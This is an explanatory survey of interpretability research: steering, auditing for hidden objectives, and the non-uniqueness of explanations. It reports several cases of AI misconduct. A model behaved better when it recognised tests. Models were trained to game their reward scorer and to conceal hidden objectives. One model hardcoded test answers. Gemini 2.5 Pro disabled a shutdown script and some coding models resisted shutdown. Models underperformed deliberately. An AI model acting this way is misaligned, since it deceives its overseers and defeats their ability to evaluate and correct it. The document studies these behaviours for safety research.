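Much recent work changes activations while the model runs instead of changing weights. Steering, for example, adds or subtracts an activation direction associated with a concept. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that such interventions are not yet reliable enough for debugging. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change can work on one prompt and fail on a similar one, and several features can appear to control the same behaviour. In one case they review, a feature for refusing requests, found with an autoencoder trained on chat data, did not carry over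 to ordinary web text.

They also give a hypothetical example in which researchers train an autoencoder on text where gender and profession always go together, and find a feature that links them. Suppressing this feature might reduce bias on similar text, but the feature might have another function in text where the link doesn't hold. The edit would then fail or damage something else. Anyone who claims to be able to edit a model therefore needs to specify one set of inputs on which the edit should work and another on which it should change nothing.

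Edits work better on models designed for them. Lee and colleagues describe a system for assessing arthritis in knee X-rays that first predicts medical concepts chosen by experts and then bases its diagnosis on those concepts. Accuracy improved considerably when experts corrected the predicted concepts. Like the sparse transformers described earlier, this model is editable because its designers built it that way, but the experts' concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

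In a project supervised by the DeepMind team, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang used a model's internals to control what it learned. Every example in their training data contained a misleading cue, and they wanted to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by removing directions associated with the unwanted concept during training. This is a more convincing use of internals than many edits, because the obvious alternative, better data, wasn't available.

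### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and awareness of being tested

Steering had its most prominent use in 2025, before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

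Anthropic's researchers looked at how Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger, and that they were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

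The DeepMind team reports that the best method was also a very simple one. The researchers took a single pair of contrasting prompts and used it to find a direction $v$ for awareness of being tested. A standard way to do this is to subtract the activations on one prompt from those on the other. During the tests, they subtracted the direction from the model's activations:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Measured misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this, although researchers had put far more effort into them.

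The result was useful because it showed that the 0% couldn't be taken at face value. But getting it didn't require knowing how the model recognises a test, or how recognition leads to better behaviour. The DeepMind team classifies the work as a use of model internals, not as interpretability.

Steering may not have done what the researchers intended, either. The direction might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. The DeepMind team doubts this but considers it important to check. It also reports that several other steering directions stopped the model from ever mentioning that it was being tested, without making blackmail more common. Either those directions only stopped the model from mentioning the test, or the direction that made blackmail more common had an additional effect.

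Steering the model in situations it already takes to be real could distinguish these possibilities. If misbehaviour rose there too, the direction would be adding misalignment. A better understanding of the mechanism would help here by showing what else the direction affects. Even if the intended reading is right, 8% is not the model's true rate of misalignment, because steering only partly removed its awareness.

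In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a flaw and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. The first group knows the answer, so it can say for certain whether the auditors succeeded.

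Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. The version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that put chocolate in recipes had the same objective. Three of the four teams of auditors had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

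This is weaker evidence for examining internals than it looks, because the successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that a small part of the training data consisted of obviously suspicious documents used to teach the objective, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. A developer whose model had acquired an objective by accident would have no such documents to find. With only four teams, the game can't show how much the weights contributed.

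Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which allows many repetitions. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the models not to confess in one of two ways, making 56 models in all. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

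| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of many raw text fragments | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the target model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the target model towards honesty | 22.3% |

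The three best tools all use only the target model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model writes a varied batch of prompts and the agent receives all the results. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent rarely used them well. For example, it never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

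Tools that examine the model's internals helped in one of the four training conditions. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they made the agent perform slightly worse. Steering for honesty did harm partly because it made the models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

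Internals did help in individual cases. One group of models expressed scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific laws on AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on one such model. Sparse autoencoder features related to AI regulation raised the count to 8, and a tool that answers questions about activations in plain language raised it to 14. However, two of the input–output tools each reached 15.

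Some of the failures reflect the auditor's ability more than the tool's. In a model that cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of what a tool uncovers. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, so the ranking of the tools may not last.

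The score is also lenient. An auditor allowed ten guesses hasn't shown the confidence needed to claim it understands a model. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a harmless model. A criterion based on auditing would need to allow only one diagnosis per model, include some harmless models, and limit false positives.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training leaves traces in a small part of a model's representations. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which auditors who had only inputs and outputs could not identify deliberately underperforming models. So the success in AuditBench of tools that use only inputs and outputs probably doesn't extend to every kind of fault.

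### Success without understanding

The main objection to this endpoint is that people can predict, edit and audit a model without understanding it. They can predict its failures from a record of how often it fails at each type of question, without a theory of why. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, changes a model without anyone examining its activations. Similarly, doctors used some effective drugs for decades before knowing how the drugs worked.

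The usual reply is to compare methods that use internals with simpler ones. Success is evidence of understanding only if knowing the mechanism lets people predict or change something they couldn't with good prompts, fine-tuning or statistics about past behaviour.

Several methods have failed this comparison. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations of sparse autoencoders. The first used 113 tasks that involved detecting a known concept in text, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. In the second, which covered 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a concept was present worked better than using the autoencoder. Prompting and fine-tuning were also both better than the autoencoder at making a model include a given concept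 in its answers.

Peng and colleagues argue that these were the wrong tasks. Anyone who can name a concept can collect examples of it, and doesn't need a method that discovers concepts unaided. They think autoencoders are valuable when nobody knows what to look for, such as when asking which concepts predict that readers will click on a headline. Auditors searching for hidden behaviour also don't know what to look for. This fits the success of autoencoders in the game with human teams, although they did little for the agent in AuditBench.

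The DeepMind team used simple methods to explain a model's behaviour and correctly predict what would change it, without using the model's internals. In an experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. The explanation has limits, since another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

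Comparison with baselines seems the right test of whether a method is useful, but it is an awkward test of understanding because the result depends on how good the baselines are. If someone invents a better way of prompting, an explanation that used to beat the baseline may stop doing so, even though no one has found a flaw in the explanation. Researchers understand the small networks that do modular addition better than almost any others, yet running one is still the easiest way to predict its answer.

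Beating the baseline isn't enough to show understanding, either. Li and colleagues' attention heads beat it for models with new training settings, even though some of the heads worked against the rule they predicted. A stricter criterion would require researchers to say correctly, in advance, why an intervention should work and where it should fail. Counterfactual simulation comes fairly close, because it rests on a specific claim about what certain activations represent. Steering Sonnet 4.5 does not, because nobody had predicted which directions would change the model's behaviour and which would only stop it from mentioning the test.

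Supporters of full reverse-engineering can reply that tasks with known answers leave out the situation they worry about most. Gao's case for it rests partly on models whose behaviour fits both an innocent explanation and a sinister one, which a baseline built from behaviour could not tell apart. AuditBench offers only limited support for the idea that examining internals would work better. None of the tools for examining internals helped with the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had these models write users' messages instead of answers, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

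## Whether one complete explanation exists and whether a person could hold it

The stricter endpoints assume that a behaviour has one correct explanation and, in most versions, that a person could read it. Researchers dispute both assumptions. If many incompatible explanations pass the same tests, passing doesn't show that an explanation is correct. And if a complete explanation is too large for a person to use, even better tools won't let us reach an endpoint that requires a person to use it.

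### One small network with 45,702 explanations

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data fit only one setting of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense under the field's tests. They used networks small enough that they could list candidate explanations and test each one.

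Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. An explanation of the network consists of an algorithm built from logic gates and the location of each gate in the network. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether A is 1 without B, or B without A. The two algorithms always give the same answer but take different steps. For example, when both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's check for at least one 1 gives 1, while both of the second algorithm's checks give 0.

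The researchers ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for logic gates that fit the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations, or 45,543 in total. In a separate search, they tried every way of assigning each of two algorithms' gates to groups of neurons. They tested each assignment with interchange interventions, the activation swaps used in causal abstraction. The network and the algorithm agreed perfectly for 159 assignments, including some for each algorithm.

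Most of these 45,702 explanations are incompatible, because they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different neurons. As the network grew from two to five neurons per layer, the median number of interpretations found by starting from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current tests can't guarantee a unique explanation.

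XOR has only four possible inputs, so it constrains an explanation much less than language does. When the researchers trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Large models do far more, so they might have fewer valid explanations. The researchers' evidence on larger networks is limited. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

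Some of the ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network in which two parts, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit containing only A gives the right output on every input, and so does one containing only B. They are equally small, so choosing the smallest doesn't settle which is correct. But if researchers set A to 0 when the input is 1, the full network still outputs 1, while the circuit with only A outputs 0. The same experiment on B rules out the other small circuit, so the correct circuit must contain both parts.

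Stronger tests can't remove all the ambiguity, however. The 159 assignments in the XOR network had already passed a test based on interventions.

### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

An interchange intervention requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually learn this map by training. It converts an activation $h$ into new coordinates $\phi(h)$, some of which represent the variable under study. They replace those coordinates with their values on another input and convert the result back:

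$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

In most work, $\phi$ is a rotation or something similarly simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, researchers can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The proof needs some fairly mild assumptions:

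- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer's activations differ between any two inputs.
- Every layer has some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the map $\phi$ can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Because a layer's activations identify the input, $\phi$ can map them to whatever the algorithm would have computed on that input. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can return an activation that makes the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires.

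Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned. They tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task that first determines the order in which the two names occur. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn this task, while those with 160 and 410 million do. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm perfectly matched models of all four sizes while their weights were still random. The models hadn't learned anything yet, so the match can't have been evidence of how they named the indirect object.

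The obvious reply is to restrict the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match with the largest model followed the model's ability much more closely during training. But this restriction assumes that the network represents information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some networks don't always do so. The researchers find the linear results more believable but concede that they can't formally justify this preference.

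Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesized variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are stricter, but they did not reveal meaningful representations in harder tasks.

Another restriction is to divide the network into separate blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains why this is a separate requirement. Even when a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, that agreement may not show where the network represents each variable.

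The most useful restriction may be to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it no longer worked. This test requires no assumption about how the network represents information. It also makes the theorem less damaging, because limited data may not be enough to learn a map that works on new inputs, even if one exists.

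### Different circuits, one computation

Researchers could also accept several explanations if they are equivalent. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason to expect many circuits for one behaviour. A large model has so many subsets of connections that some very different subsets must add up to nearly the same result. If the model prefers the right answer by a clear margin, these subsets all produce the same prediction.

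Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for circuits that differ in structure but do the same thing. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. They ran the same circuit-finding method several times on five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were in the training data, and found 75 circuits. The circuits had different connections, but most of those found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the core that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens also worked.

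They checked that their tests could detect a real difference, using small transformers that applied one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations had shown that the rules used different parts of these models, and the tests correctly detected that the computations differed. This control makes the main result much more convincing. The method removes connections one at a time, so when two are redundant it keeps one of them, and small differences in the data can determine which.

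Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. He varied the circuit-finding method, the ablation, the metric and other choices, using only options from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed his threshold. A fixed program then converted each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends on a few parts in late layers, or on many parts in early ones.

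Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28%) to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The circuits weren't functionally interchangeable either, scoring 0.015 on a measure of agreement where 0 means no more than chance.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement between good circuits. One of the four metrics rejected only 13 of 3,960 circuits, while the others rejected 63% to 78%, so more than half of the circuits compared had passed the most lenient metric. Comparing only circuits judged by the same metric lowered the disagreement to 59%, but over three-quarters of those pairs came from the lenient metric. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, disagreement about the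 layers was 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits.

The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one method and varied the inputs, while Mahale varied the method. A single method may draw from a set of interchangeable circuits while other methods find something else. Mahale's results come from one model and one task, and he doesn't claim they apply to larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident.

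### Comparing two models without explaining either

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Sun and Toneva use this definition to test whether two models work in the same way when nobody has explained either.

Their method makes a variant of each model by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour. It then checks whether the model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If $s$ counts how often the variant is closer, over $n$ rounds with two comparisons in each, the score is

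$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the variants are always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If the variant and the other model are closer equally often, $s/n$ is 1 and the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers. They wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting, and made 100 transformers from each program. Transformers made from the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

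The method would be valuable if it let researchers explain a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. For the indirect-object task, it suggests that an explanation of Pythia 160M would also apply to Pythia 2.8B. But to make the variants, researchers must already know which parts don't matter, and Mahale's results suggest that different methods would give different lists. A high score also doesn't identify the shared explanation, so it can't settle which of the 45,702 explanations of the XOR network is right.

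### When several explanations are good enough

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique and requiring only that it can be used to predict and control behaviour. They compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so an engineer can use either.

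This works only if the competing explanations make the same predictions. An explanation that attributes a behaviour to early layers and one that attributes it to late layers imply different results for some ablations, so at least one of them should fail.

An experiment could establish how much it matters that a behaviour can have more than one explanation. Several teams would independently explain the same behaviour, under a standard fixed in advance that includes new inputs and interventions. Wherever their explanations differed, the teams would write down what each one predicts and test it. If the tests eliminated all but one explanation, or if the remaining ones always predicted the same results, non-uniqueness would matter little. Supporters of full reverse-engineering care most about situations that nobody can test, such as what a model would do once it was sure nobody was watching.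 If the remaining explanations made different predictions about those situations, non-uniqueness would be a serious problem.

### What a person would have to know

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the earlier objection that a model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. In his reply to Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he asks what "full understanding" would mean and considers progressively weaker versions of it.

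The strongest version of the criterion requires that a person be able to answer any question about the model without relying on another system to answer it. Shah thinks this is unattainable, and a rough calculation supports his view. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Studying each for one minute would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, not counting the connections between them.

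In a weaker version, the person can spend unlimited time on one question and look up only what is relevant. Shah replies that they would still need to show that no structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer, which again involves all of the detail.

This argument is strongest for questions about what a model never does. Showing that a model never inserts a flaw into code for a certain customer requires ruling out every mechanism that could do so, whereas finding one mechanism that does so is enough to show that it sometimes happens. Safety cases often need claims about what a model never does, but many useful explanations don't.

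In the weakest version, the person gives a good informal argument that is more reliable than anything a pragmatic method provides. Shah says self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make this hard in practice. He also doesn't see why anyone would still call this goal ambitious. He supports most of the research that Gao describes and thinks they may not disagree much about what to do, but he objects to justifying that research with a goal that is probably impossible.

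### Self-repair

In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when researchers ablate one part, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. The ablated part can then look unimportant even though it normally performs most of the computation being studied.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair also varies between inputs, so researchers can't measure it once and correct for it everywhere. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who review this finding in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that in brains, interventions can also make a part seem more important than it is. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, because the sudden change disturbs other regions that the song depends on. Birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song.

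Removing several parts together can reveal the compensation, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. That is too many for a person to examine one by one, and some backups might appear only when more than three heads are removed. Self-repair supports Shah's point about hidden structure. It also weakens the case for a unique explanation, since a circuit can work with either the main part or its backup.

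### Gao's case, and explanations that machines hold

Gao concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. He notes that circuits have become much simpler. The indirect-object circuit of 2022 contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of 1,664. His team's circuits in sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He hopes for a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, whose recurring patterns would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2.

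Recurring patterns are the best answer to Shah's argument about detail. A programmer can understand a database without memorising its records, and a person might similarly understand how a model stores facts without knowing every fact. This depends on how much of the model consists of reusable mechanisms rather than one-off exceptions. Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in his team's sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits they isolated, so the successes may not be typical. A hidden trigger could also be one of the exceptions, and a person who understood only the general mechanisms could miss it.

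*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, responds to the view that explanations must become uselessly complex as models improve. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and because they are closed and deterministic. This is a good argument for trying, but biologists make progress without a complete explanation of any animal, so the comparison supports partial understanding more than Gao's goal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped found interpretability research, now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. Nanda doubts that researchers could overcome the obstacles before competition pushes companies to deploy systems at or above human level.

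A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay suggested that researchers might be able to explain a model on every small region of its inputs and still have no single explanation that covers them all. This would affect both disputes, and it would mean that a person could understand any one of the model's answers but never the model as a whole.

Machines could hold an explanation that is too large for a person. A supporter of Gao's position suggests that AI may automate much of the research. ARC wants algorithms to read its explanations, though its methods can't yet handle an AlgZoo network with 432 weights. Relying on machines in this way doesn't meet the strongest version of understanding, which excludes handing questions to another system. The answers could still be reliable if a simple program can check the explanation, as in the proofs about finding the largest number. If the reader is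 a large model that nobody understands, people have to trust that model instead.

Two kinds of measurement would help settle whether a person could hold an explanation. Researchers could train a series of increasingly large models and measure the shortest explanation of each that passes the same strict test. Gao's hope would look reasonable if explanations grew far more slowly than the models, but Shah would be right about any large model if they grew in proportion. To test claims about what a model never does, researchers could give people explanations of many models, some with a rare hidden behaviour and some without, and count how often they wrongly conclude that a model has none.

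### Combining tests into one standard

A false explanation can pass any single test, so several researchers propose requiring more than one. Three independent tests that each eliminate 90% of false explanations would together eliminate 99.9%, but about 45 of 45,543 false explanations would still pass. Real tests often use the same inputs and ablations, so they are not fully independent and would eliminate fewer.

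Hu and colleagues at Georgia Tech and McGill University base their proposal on the history of neuroscience and set out what different kinds of evidence can and can't establish. The table applies some of their principles to a model that does subtraction.

| Evidence | What researchers still have to show |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the sign of the answer from the activations | That the model uses this information |
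| Removing a head makes the model omit minus signs | What the head computes |
| Researchers know what several heads compute | How the heads depend on one another |
| The account holds for one trained copy of the model | What stays the same in other copies and conditions |

Hu and colleagues also ask researchers to consider whether heads, neurons or larger patterns are the right things to study, and to check how much each result depends on how they measured it. They don't set thresholds, so researchers can use the proposal to identify missing evidence but not to decide when they have enough.

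Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5*, an unsigned web page, describes a stricter standard. An explanation reaches the highest of five tiers only if researchers know what every component does and can trace information from input to output. They must also confirm a new numerical prediction and show where the mechanism stops working. The explanation applies only to a stated model and set of inputs, and it drops out of the top tier if anyone finds an unexplained component.

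The page gives the one-layer network for modular addition as an example. The example arguably fails the page's own test, because the 2023 explanation did not explain how the MLP carries out its step. The network is also tiny, and by the page's own account, completeness remains difficult and resource-intensive in real models with dozens of components.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, want a standard that a program can apply. They require an explanation to describe each part of the model well enough to reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen error. The parts must also combine into the whole. They prefer the shortest explanation that meets these conditions. Ayonrinde co-wrote the paper, which builds on his and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness, so it isn't independent support for that definition. Checking every part makes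 it harder for errors to cancel. Preferring the shortest explanation may still leave ties, as it did in the XOR networks, and length depends partly on what the reader already knows.

None of these three proposals requires different analysts to reach the same conclusion. Mahale suggests adding that requirement for evidence that companies submit to regulators. The evidence would count only if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of all defensible analyses reached the same conclusion, where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement that the regulator tolerates. Even with $\alpha$ at 0.2, 80% of the analyses would have to agree, about twice the 41% that Mahale found for the indirect-object circuit.

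## How the endpoint changes the measured time to understanding

The measured lag between a model's release and researchers' understanding of it depends mostly on the endpoint. Researchers understood Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it by one endpoint, but by another, nobody yet understands GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019.

### Defining the lag

The lag is the time from a model's release until it meets a given endpoint. If $s(t)$ is the best score anyone has published for the model by date $t$, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $r$ is the release date, then

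$$L = \min\{t : s(t) \ge \tau\} - r$$

A developer can study a model before releasing it, which would make $L$ negative. The lags below count this as zero.

If no score has reached the threshold by the date $c$ when observation stops, the lag is censored, meaning we know only that $L > c - r$. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Omitting censored lags makes a field look faster than it is. Suppose three models met an endpoint after 3, 5 and 10 months, and two others haven't met it after 30 and 40 months. The average of the three known lags is 6 months. The median of all five is 10 months, and it will stay at 10 however long the last two take.

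Recent models also can't have long completed lags. A model released in January 2026 could have a lag of at most about nine months by early October. A list of completed lags would therefore make the newest models look quickest to understand even if methods hadn't improved.

### From zero to more than 91 months

The lags in this table are this reference's own arithmetic. Observation stops on 7 October 2026.

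| Model | Result | Release | Date of result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steering changes its behaviour in an audit | September 2025 | Before release | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | First large study of its features | 4 March 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 78 days |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs for selected prompts | Early November 2024 | 27 March 2025 | About 5 months |
| GPT-4 | Autoencoder recovers 98.2% of the loss at one layer | March 2023 | June 2024 | About 15 months |
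| GPT-2 small | First detailed circuit for one behaviour | February 2019 | November 2022 | About 45 months |
| GPT-2 small | Account of the whole model | February 2019 | None yet | More than 91 months |

Both dates for Claude 3 Sonnet and the date of Lindsey and colleagues' paper on Haiku are exact. AWS's *Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced on 4 March that customers could use the model, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) published their study of its features, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, on 21 May. The other dates are the commonly cited ones, so lags calculated from them could be off by a few weeks. The lag of zero for Sonnet 4.5 relies on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which a team at a rival company describes the steering as part of an audit before deployment.

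The last row assumes that nobody has explained the whole of GPT-2 small. That is very likely true, because ARC wrote in January 2026 that the field was not close to fully understanding networks with at most 1,408 weights, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million. ARC's standard is unusually strict, but even the inventory of GPT-2 small's attention heads, which used a looser standard, left out the MLPs. If nobody explains the whole model before then, the lag will pass 94 months in December 2026.

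The shorter lags for newer models aren't good evidence that understanding is speeding up, because the endpoints also differ. Finding a steering direction can take a single pair of prompts, while tracing a circuit takes a long series of experiments. GPT-2 small is the only model that appears twice, and changing its endpoint at least doubles its lag.

Most rows also record the first result of a certain kind, not the date when a score passed a preset threshold. The study of Claude 3 Sonnet is an example. Gao and colleagues note that one of its autoencoders had 34 million features, of which only 12 million were ever active in a sample of ten million tokens. This autoencoder would have failed an endpoint that required most features to be in use.

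### Changing one choice at a time

The 15-month figure for GPT-4 assumes a threshold of, say, 95% of the loss recovered under zero ablation. It also assumes that time is measured from the model's release, that the developer's own result counts, and that nobody else has to replicate it. The next table changes one of these four choices at a time.

| What changes | GPT-4's lag |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 15 months |
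| Threshold: GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place must match a model trained with half its compute | More than 42 months |
| Start: the clock starts when the method is available, in autumn 2023 | About 8 months |
| Access: someone outside OpenAI must obtain the result | More than 42 months |
| Confirmation: a second group must repeat the result | More than 42 months |

The threshold matters because this autoencoder scored only 10% on the compute measure described earlier, and no later published autoencoder for GPT-4 seems to have done much better. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lag is just as sensitive to the threshold. Its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, so a threshold of 20% gives a lag of about 5 months, while a threshold of 50% has still not been met after 23 months, which leaves the lag censored.

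A fixed threshold may also lengthen lags as models grow. In a series of models built like GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error with the same number of active features.

Starting the clock later shortens GPT-4's lag because OpenAI released the model before the method was ready. Templeton and colleagues say they had demonstrated sparse autoencoders eight months before their study, half a year after GPT-4's release and about five months before Claude 3 Sonnet's. If each lag is measured from when both the model and the method existed, the difference between the two lags shrinks from about 12 months to about 5. GPT-2 small's 45 months include an even longer wait, since hardly anyone was looking for circuits in language models in 2019.

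The count could also start earlier, because developers have the finished weights before release. If OpenAI had GPT-4's weights six months before release, its lag from the end of training was 21 months. Release is the right starting point for asking whether people understood a model when they began to rely on it. Counting from the start of each project would be better for comparing how quickly different methods work, but papers rarely give that date.

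For GPT-4, the access and confirmation endpoints give the same censored lag because OpenAI hasn't published the model's weights. Gao and colleagues made a website where anyone can view the features of the GPT-4 autoencoder, and they released the autoencoders they trained on GPT-2 small. A visitor to the website can judge whether a GPT-4 feature looks meaningful, but can't splice the autoencoder into GPT-4 and measure the loss. Outsiders can't rerun the experiments on the Claude models either. But OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 small, and outsiders found the indirect-object circuit in that model.

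Confirming a finding can take years even when the weights are public. Researchers retested the indirect-object circuit in 2024, about five years after GPT-2 small's release, with mixed results. Repeating a method also doesn't necessarily confirm what it originally found. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire largely followed Anthropic's procedure but used a simpler non-linear function in its transcoders. The replication is evidence that the method works, but it doesn't confirm any particular finding about Haiku.

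### Requiring every test

If one explanation has to pass $n$ tests, its lag is at least as long as the longest of the separate lags:

$$L_{\text{all}} \ge \max(L_1, \dots, L_n)$$

If a standard requires one explanation to pass every test, its lag can be longer than the longest lag for any single test, because different explanations may have passed the separate tests. If the lag for any test is censored, the combined lag is censored too. A standard that accepts any one test has the shortest of the separate lags.

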